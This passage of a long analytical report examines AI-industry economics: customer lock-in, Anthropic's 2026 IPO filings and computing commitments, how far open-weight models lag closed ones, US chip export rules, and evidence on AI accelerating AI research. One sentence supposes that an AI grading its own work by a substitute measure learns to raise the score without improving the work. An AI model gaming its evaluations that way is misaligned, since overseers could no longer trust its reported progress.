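Stored context is one way to build such a product. A business that has used an assistant for a year has accumulated conversation history, indexed documents, custom instructions and tests written around that assistant's behaviour, all of which an equally good rival would lack at first. OpenAI's company knowledge feature and Anthropic's Claude Cowork both move in this direction. But much of what a company knows is in the customer, accounting and staff records it keeps in Salesforce, SAP and Workday, and AI developers have little access to those systems. A developer could get round this by controlling the software that coordinates a customer's agents, unless open standards make that software easy to swap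 too.

Embedded agents could make customers more dependent on the developers that sell them. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur describe as perhaps the first release from a major AI company that works more like a colleague than a tool. An agent that works with every team picks up knowledge that nobody has written down, and a company that stopped using it would lose that knowledge. Sellers of such agents could also compete for the money that businesses spend on wages, which far exceeds their software budgets. Narayanan and Kapur expect buyers to resist these agents more than anything else the developers offer.

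Developers also earn fees for redesigning how people work, by sending engineers to work inside customers' businesses and partnering with consulting firms. But the fees end with the project, and each new customer adds to the cost of skilled staff, so this work looks more like consulting than software. It protects later profits mainly if the redesigned work depends on the developer's own products.

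Bundling favours established companies. Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365, and Google includes Gemini in Workspace. The assistant seems free to customers who already pay for the package, while OpenAI or Anthropic has to persuade them to make a separate purchase. Google can also spend heavily on its models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80bn for its AI build-out, and warned that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting".

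Other methods have worked less well so far. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT failed to create a network of outside developers like the one that keeps people on Windows. Charging for results, such as a fee for each resolved support request, invites both sides to cheat. Customers can pack several problems into one request, and suppliers can close requests without fixing anything.

Some customers may stay for reasons no developer planned. OpenAI brought back its GPT-4o model after users who had grown attached to it protested. Buyers of advice or writing often can't judge its quality even after receiving it, so they choose by reputation, as they do with lawyers. Price competition can then be weak even though switching is easy.

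### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, gave the first detailed look at a frontier developer's finances. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported revenue of $16.3bn for the first half of the year, up from $1.16bn a year earlier. In the second quarter, revenue of $11.6bn was 2.08 times the $5.6bn cost of computing, including the computing used to train new models. Lorica put the same ratio at about 0.4 in early 2025.

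Anthropic's half-year net loss of $80.7bn is a poor measure of how the business performed, because $72.4bn of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. The operating loss for the half was $693m. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter, so it must have had an operating loss of about $1.67bn in the first.

The cost of serving customers is a better test of pricing power. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts this cost at $2.4bn for the half-year, up 135%. That gives a gross margin of 85%, the figure in Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The same numbers imply a gross margin of about 12% a year earlier. Customers were therefore paying far more in 2026 than it cost to serve them, which would not happen in a market that had reached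 the Bertrand outcome.

Gross margin leaves out research, and Anthropic has some discretion over how it divides computing costs between research and customers. Kahn reports $9.7bn of research computing for the half-year, but that figure probably overlaps with the $2.4bn, because otherwise computing would have cost $6.5bn in the first quarter, slightly more than the company's total operating expenses for that quarter. Revenue per dollar of all computing includes research and doesn't depend on how the costs are divided.

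An amended filing a week later added third-quarter results. Revenue growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the previous quarter, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m. Rijo quotes two main causes of the loss from the filing. Anthropic spent $5.0bn on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, and took $2.0bn of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and employees' share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%.

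Nolan found that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600m off revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have been only 3.5% higher, so price competition had done little damage by the end of September. But Anthropic made some of its largest cuts during September, including the lower price of Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, so those cuts could have affected only the last few days or weeks of the quarter.

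### Bills that Anthropic cannot cancel

Tully counted $630bn of computing contracts in the October prospectus. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, so it must pay roughly $441bn whether or not it needs the capacity. Its customers have committed to much less. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8bn of contracted revenue still to come. The company has been trying to narrow this gap by offering cheaper tokens to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years.

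The size of the commitment depends on what is counted. Kahn gives at least $475bn for cloud services and as much as $750bn with chip leases. The $895.4bn in the amended filing covers all purchase commitments and leases, including some that Anthropic signed after September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175bn of estimated computing payments outside that total, which would bring the sum to more than $1 trillion.

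Rijo describes the $895.4bn as spending over about two decades. Spread evenly, that would be $45bn a year, about two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent slightly under half of its revenue on computing. It could meet the payments if it grew moderately, but they won't be spread evenly, and the company has other expenses.

Fixed costs make profits very sensitive to prices. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was 8.4% of revenue, so an 8.4% price cut would have eliminated it if customers had bought the same number of tokens. A 30% cut would have produced an operating loss of about $2.5bn. Lower prices might attract enough extra use to offset the cut, but only if Anthropic has the capacity to serve it.

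Anthropic had $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The offering probably added about $67bn before fees, based on the final price of $83 and the 801 million shares Anthropic planned to sell, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would cover several years of losses like those in the example, but not the commitments themselves if revenue stopped growing.

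Suppliers and lenders share the risk. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traced some of the contracts through other companies' filings. SpaceX supplies Anthropic with capacity for $1.25bn a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. Anthropic can therefore leave if demand falls, and SpaceX, which sells the competing Grok models, can withdraw capacity when it is scarce. A separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35bn of debt. The chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed $29bn of that debt, so it could bear part of the loss if Anthropic could not pay.

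### OpenAI and the suppliers

OpenAI's reported results early in the year looked much worse than Anthropic's. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* cites a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI had first-quarter revenue of about $5.7bn and an operating margin of around –122%, which implies a loss of about $7bn. Anthropic's operating margin for the same quarter works out at about –35%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the OpenAI figures are unaudited and the two companies may define their costs differently. Still, companies with similar revenue and products can apparently have very different losses. OpenAI's sales have grown a great deal since then, and there are no comparable figures for its profits after the summer price cuts.

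The companies that supply computing have a longer record of large profits. Nvidia made a net profit of $72.9bn on revenue of $130.5bn in the year to January 2025, according to its annual report. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $39.8bn on sales of $107.6bn in 2024. These results predate the boom in AI agents, and Amazon's include a lot of business unrelated to AI. But they fit Teece's account, because chips and data centres were complements that every developer needed and few companies could provide.

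The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo expect this pattern to last. They think profits will go to companies that supply hardware and physical infrastructure, and to those that implement AI inside businesses. Narayanan and Kapur largely agree about where the value lies, but object that model developers can move into implementation themselves.

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, argues by contrast that scarce computing will let developers keep high gross margins. Scarcity lets them charge more for tokens, but it also raises what they pay for extra chips. A developer that secured long contracts early keeps the extra revenue, while one that runs short has to pay much of it to a supplier. Anthropic seems to have been in both positions in the third quarter, with cheaper capacity under multi-year contracts plus $5.0bn of more expensive computing.

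### Pricing power or temporary scarcity

One reading of Anthropic's accounts is that the company has durable pricing power, because customers pay several times what it costs to serve them and use more each year. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from 950 a year earlier. Its revenue therefore does not depend only on a few large buyers, although the top five account for about a quarter of it.

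On the second reading, Anthropic had the best models for a popular new kind of work when computing capacity was scarce, and its advantage will fade as rivals improve and more data centres open. High retention would be expected in this case too, because customers who are quickly expanding their use of agents spend more whether or not they could easily leave. The slowdown in the third quarter fits this reading better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it partly to weaker models, since users disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also says the dip may have been seasonal, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. A company whose customers were locked in should not suffer much from one disappointing generation of models, but growth of 47% in three months hardly suggests that customers were leaving in large numbers.

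Later accounts should help to separate the two readings:

| Item in the accounts | If pricing power lasts | If the advantage is temporary |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost to price cuts and discounts ($600m in the third quarter) | Stays small beside the growth in usage | Grows as rivals gain capacity |
| Revenue per dollar of computing (2.08 in the second quarter) | Holds up when new data centres open | Falls as prices drop or capacity stands idle |
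| Contracted future revenue ($10.8bn in June) | Rises without larger discounts | Rises only in return for larger discounts |
| Growth after a rival releases a better model | Continues with little change | Slows sharply, or revenue falls |

Profit alone could be misleading. Anthropic expects to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. If the long-term contracts cost a third less, replacing all $5.0bn of it would add about $1.7bn a quarter to profit, even if the company gained no power over its prices. A large new data centre that opened before customers needed it would temporarily reduce profit, even under the first reading. The effect of price cuts on revenue is therefore more informative than the operating margin, if one can tell how much of each cut reflects lower running costs.

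Investors have so far leaned towards the optimistic reading. *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that the offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, at a price above the expected range. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares closed at just over $97 on the first day. But the valuation depends on future growth. Cape Fear Advisors estimated the ten-year return for a buyer who paid $2 trillion for the company, the figure in press reports before the sale. If revenue reached $193bn in the next year and then grew at the best ten-year pace that Google's parent Alphabet has managed from $60bn of revenue, the buyer would earn 11.4–13.9% a year. If the third quarter's slowdown continued and next year's revenue was $82bn, the buyer would earn 2.2–4.5% a year, less than a US government bond pays. The fourth-quarter accounts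 will be the first to include three full months of September's price cuts.

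## How fast rivals catch up

A developer can charge a premium for a better model only until rivals match it, so profit forecasts depend on how long that takes (the catch-up lag). In most estimates from 2026, the best open-weight model is three to seven months behind the best closed one.

### How a capability spreads

Capabilities spread fastest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because rivals can use them as the starting point for further training. The developer cannot reverse the decision. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. The main limits on this spread are developers' unwillingness to publish, restrictive licences and the cost of running a large model.

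Even if the leader keeps its weights secret, a follower can buy access and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that countermeasures by OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Chinese developers. According to an unnamed source, the countermeasures were part of the reason Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. Distillation is hard to block completely because a distiller's requests can look like an ordinary customer's. But it doesn't give a follower the leader's users, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed developers may gain an edge by training directly on user feedback.

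Rivals learn which methods work from published research. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten open-weight designs from January and February 2026 and explains them partly through shared techniques, such as mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. Developers can slow this learning by publishing less. Papers also tend to leave out failed experiments and the details of how data was prepared.

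Employees who move to a rival bring some of the knowledge it lacks. Patience (2026) reported in *Edition 15* of his newsletter that Uday Ruddarraju, a former xAI executive, would replace the head of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Employers can retain staff by granting them shares that they forfeit if they leave early, and confidentiality agreements limit what former employees may disclose. However, California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, bans most non-compete agreements. A new employee may still need a large team and many chips to repeat what worked elsewhere.

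The computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, so followers can match older models at lower cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 needed about a sixth as many in December 2024 and scored seven points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Some of that saving may have come from published methods or distillation, so these ways of catching up overlap. Followers still need enough chips, and the leader can use the same savings to train a better model.

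### Why measures of the lag disagree

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to find, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a public closed model had scored at least as well. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared, so the later figure measures how dated the best open-weight model was rather than how quickly Moonshot had caught up.

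The lag therefore depends on how often developers publish as well as how good their models are. Suppose a single developer publishes weights every six months, and each model is two months behind on release. The lag rises from two months to eight before the next release and averages five. If the developer publishes once a year, with each model still two months behind on release, the lag rises to 14 months and averages eight.

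Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged the daily lag between open-weight and closed models from January to late May 2026. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, their method, which Epoch AI published, re-estimates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of those estimates. The average lag was four months by this measure, and six months when they required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright.

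The choice of index matters as much. Applying Raschka's rule to Epoch AI's scores gives very different lags for the same models:

| Open-weight model | Days behind on Artificial Analysis's index | Days behind on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 71 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | 95 | At least 133 |

Tiny differences in score can change the measured lag a lot because the frontier advances in jumps. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1 scored 0.17 points more than OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the first closed model to match it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 38 days after GPT-4o. If Llama had scored 0.2 points less, its lag would have been 71 days on this index too, instead of 33.

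SemiAnalysis compared models on the benchmarks in use when the models were released. By that measure, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4o was DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1. Old benchmarks stop separating models once the best ones get nearly everything right, so the choice of benchmarks partly determines when a follower seems to have caught up.

Developers can also tune their models to public tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8–10 months behind on those with private questions. Epoch AI warns that open-weight developers may optimise harder for public benchmarks, so its own estimate of the gap may be too low.

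The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity skills of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had found its predecessor, GLM-5.2, four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. GLM-5.2's gaps were below or at the low end of the 6–10 months that AISI had measured for most of 2025. Because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, we can't conclude that the gap widened again between July and October.

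CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with AISI's result. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November and February, but two closed models had made unusually large advances in April.

None of these estimates counts models that developers have not released. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before selling it, followers are about three months further behind the leader's best work than the public comparison suggests. Followers have unreleased models too, so the gap between two developers could be smaller or larger than the gap between their products. Anyone forecasting which company will make the next advance has to account for unreleased models, though buyers can ignore them.

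### What a few months are worth

Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a three-month lag equals 3.5 points (14 × 3/12). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 12 weeks apart, differ by almost exactly that much. Their margins of error overlap, so a gap of this size is barely measurable.

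Converting points back into months is less reliable. Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of eight points, which at 14 points a year is nearly seven months, not four. Most of the difference comes from their lenient definition of catching up. The frontier was also rising faster than usual, by about 18 points a year between December 2025 and April 2026. At that pace, eight points is a little over five months. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months will represent a larger gap in ability. The 14-point rate applies only to Epoch AI's general index, so it can't be used to estimate the cybersecurity gap or to interpret the 31 points that separated Kimi K3.1 Pro from the leader, Fable 5.2, on Artificial Analysis's index.

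Paying more for a stronger model gains a buyer nothing if a weaker one can do all the buyer's tasks. AISI compared the cost of cybersecurity tasks that two models both solved every time. At list prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. A lower price doesn't make up for that if the user needs the later steps.

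Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model completes 99% of steps correctly and another 98%, and a single mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task, the first model succeeds 90% of the time and the second 82%, so a buyer who can check the result may prefer the cheaper model and retry when it fails. On a 100-step task, their success rates fall to 37% and 13%. The better model is nearly three times as likely to finish, which matters most when failed attempts are expensive or hard to detect.

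Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to estimate that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so that ratio corresponds to a lag of about 4.4 months. Mozilla concluded that both kinds of model could do tasks under eight hours, but only closed models could do those of 8–12 hours. A model succeeds half the time at its upper limit, so a business that needs dependable results would have to set a lower one.

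According to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable work possible, so the set of tasks that only closed models can do keeps changing. The leader can therefore earn a lasting premium even if rivals stay only a few months behind.

Extrapolating the lag is risky because distillation and published methods mainly help a follower approach the leader, and they help less as the gap closes. For example, Mozilla found that open models were doubling their task length every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If we extrapolated both rates, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. In *Prediction*, Dborin discussed a chart of the lag and forecast that a frontier open model would appear on 3 December 2026. That was the day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

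### How many developers keep up

By the OECD's count, the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and each typically kept its place for only a few months. The number of language models on sale rose from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026. With so many launches, someone is more likely to beat any given offer within months, so stays can be short even if the typical developer is catching up no faster than before. Only about one developer in six had a place among the best offers, and the OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic.

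Rivals have caught up with the leading model in weeks but have seldom stayed ahead. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI held the record for all but 39 days between September 2024 and 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 overtook it. Google led on those 39 days, 16 of them in spring 2025 and 23 after Gemini 3 Pro took the record that November. A forecaster who looked only at how quickly rivals matched each model would have missed OpenAI's long lead.

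The record holder did not necessarily win the most business. Anthropic received most of the spending on Vercel's gateway in the months before June, although none of its models held the record then. Customers may have cared more about particular skills, such as coding, than about a general score.

### How one decision can move the lag

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could lengthen the lag by limiting Chinese developers' access to chips. Earlier export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, said the new rule should stop companies from getting round those restrictions through remote access.

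Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American companies.

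"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Twelve million units is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Running at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would take about seven months to complete that training run. A developer could also use chips inside China, so the rule would not necessarily make training take that long.

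Unnamed people cited by The Business Times said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. In the earlier example, that change alone added three months to the average lag. The real effect would be smaller if other developers published strong models between Moonshot's releases, and larger if each Moonshot model was also weaker on release. The same report said the rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai has already looked for ways round the shortage. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large.

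Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the Chinese lag could reach nine months, or 10.5 points at Epoch AI's usual rate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also expects a lag of nine months, compared with three to six months before. Parekh notes that the United States and its AI companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month. If the lag does reach nine months, it will be hard to tell which of these measures caused it.

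Developers' decisions about whether to publish their weights can change the lag faster than export controls can. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed model that Patience places at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model so far. If Meta had published Muse Wonder's weights instead, the open-weight lag might have fallen to almost nothing that day. Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from either model. Its advertising business can pay for models that it gives away, while a company that depends on selling access could lose more revenue by doing the same.

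By December Amazon's Ergo was the leading American open-weight model. Raschka found it 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the short overall lag depended on Chinese developers publishing their weights. If they stopped, people could still use the weights already published. The lag would then grow by a day each day until someone else published a better model, which could shorten it overnight.

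Governments can influence that choice too. Mozilla reported that officials in Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The November rule removed an export-control category for model weights. The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025 as part of a wider rule, which the next administration chose not to enforce.

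## Whether a leader could pull away

A three-month lead earns a developer only a brief premium if three months of progress remain worth about as much as they are now. Research feedback, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, could make each month of progress larger than the last. The capability gap between the leader and a rival could then keep growing even if the rival stayed three months behind.

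### How AI could speed up its own research

A developer uses its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. This speeds up its research, so a better model arrives sooner and does a larger share of the work on the next one.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is. Suppose a developer takes 12 months to double its models' capability, and each doubling also doubles the speed of its research. If the next doubling takes the same amount of work, it takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the formula gives infinite capability after 24 months. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the faster research only offsets the extra work, and every doubling takes 12 months. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the second doubling takes 18 months and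 progress slows.

Several things limit how quickly a leader could pull away. An essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering under which the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does eight weeks of a ten-week project ten times as fast, the project still takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would take two weeks.

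Computing power also limits how fast a leader could pull away. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the company could otherwise use those chips to serve customers. Large training runs take months, and new data centres take years. Problems also get harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. Finally, a computer can automatically check a proof or the result of a game, but not whether a new model design is promising. An AI that grades its own work by some substitute measure may learn to raise the score without improving the work.

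### Two firms three months apart

If two firms follow the same exponential path, with one three months behind the other, the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. For example, if capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 1.19 times as capable as the follower (2 to the power 3/12).

Suppose instead that the firms get the strongest feedback in the earlier example, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability then grows as 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the date in months and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The follower has the leader's capability from three months earlier, 1/(*T* − *t* + 3), so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is (*T* − *t* + 3)/(*T* − *t*).

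| Months before *T* | Ratio with feedback | Ratio under steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.125 | 1.19 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.19 |

Two years before *T*, the firms are closer in capability than they would be under steady growth, and someone comparing their products would see little sign that the leader would pull away. Three months before *T*, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. The follower still reaches every level exactly three months after the leader, so measuring the catch-up lag in months wouldn't reveal the change.

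No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula must fail at some point before *T*. If growth slows and both firms level off at the same ceiling, the follower catches up three months after the leader gets there. The leader would then keep an advantage only if it had used its temporary lead to gain something durable, such as customers who can't easily leave or contracts for scarce chips.

The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, followers distil the leader's models, hire its staff and read its research, which shortens the lag, although a leader that kept its best model for internal research would give them less to copy. The firms may have different amounts of computing power. The capability ratio is in arbitrary units, so twice the capability needn't be worth twice the price.

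A simpler way for a leader to pull away would be to speed up while others didn't. Two developers 3.5 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index are about three months apart at the usual pace of 14 points a year. If the leader doubled its pace to 28 points a year and the other didn't speed up, the gap after a year would be 17.5 points, which would take the follower 15 months to cover. A forecast of a breakaway therefore depends heavily on whether one company is accelerating or all of them are.

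### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

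Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives details of the calculation. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case the real acceleration was smaller than 1.9, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

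Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Adding the newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the jump look more like a trend.

Faster progress isn't necessarily due to AI. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Epoch AI dated the faster trend from early 2024, when AI could do little research. METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, though it guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted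 for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Outsiders can't check the guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement much more for the share due to AI than for the benchmark trend.

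### Why a doubled pace implies much faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, for reasons Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Capability depends on training computing multiplied by software improvements, which are methods that get more out of the same chips. AI research speeds up only the software. Suppose computing and software each supplied half of past growth. If computing keeps growing at the same rate, software has to grow three times as fast to double total growth (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If software supplied two-thirds of past growth, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

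Software improvements depend on researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, with research output proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, she raises her estimate of the labour needed to triple output to about tenfold. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is worth more than employing ten times as many people, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

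Anthropic's staff informally estimated a similar figure, about twelvefold, but that agreement is weaker support than it looks. The tenfold estimate depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If research output depended a quarter on labour and three-quarters on computing, doubling output would take 16 times the labour and tripling it 81 times. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people seldom give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

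Code output is an even worse guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Infobae (2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, reported a multiple of over 45 for the third quarter, citing the company's securities filing. If both figures measure the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, far more than any estimate of the change in the pace of progress.

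Anthropic has also estimated the share of research that its model Claude leads under human supervision. Based on ratings by the company's own models, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Projections from those two numbers depend heavily on the curve a forecaster chooses. Starting from 1%, a straight line reaches 100% in about February 2028. Constant percentage growth reaches it in November 2026, which is plainly too early. An S-shaped curve, which slows as it nears the top, passes 90% in February 2027. Claude could also lead research without doing it well, and the last few per cent may include the most important decisions.

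### Google's different answer

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on that model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI had automated parts of the work, but people were still involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

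Google's coding figures show how AI can be widely used without progress speeding up. Huxiu reports that by September, AI produced 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. But only 11.9% of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning a person gave instructions fewer than three times. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts. If those people were the bottleneck, having AI write more of the code would have saved little time.

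A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This seemed to contradict the report, but he was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI that does so alone.

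Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. AI would then be a major factor in its progress even though that progress wasn't accelerating. The situation may also have changed between September and late November. The report is probably the better evidence, since it measured the overall pace, while an executive interviewed about successful products has good reason to emphasise whatever sounds most advanced.

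Google's finding is harder to reconcile with METR's. Anthropic may have gained more from AI, perhaps because its models are better at coding. But the two companies used different indices, and METR's estimate included unreleased models and compared progress with a particular earlier period. The plausible range starts at 1.3, and the figure is 1.4 when all developers' models are included, so part of the disagreement could come from measurement. Nobody can tell how much unless other companies grant similar access.

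### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built the AI Futures Model to simulate how AI could speed up AI research. The model starts from projections of computing power and the number of human researchers. In the simulation, as AI gets better at coding, an AI company can run more experiments with the same staff, though the supply of chips limits how many. As AI gets better at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, the company learns more from each one. Both speed up software progress, which further improves the AI's coding and research taste, though each improvement takes more effort to find than the last.

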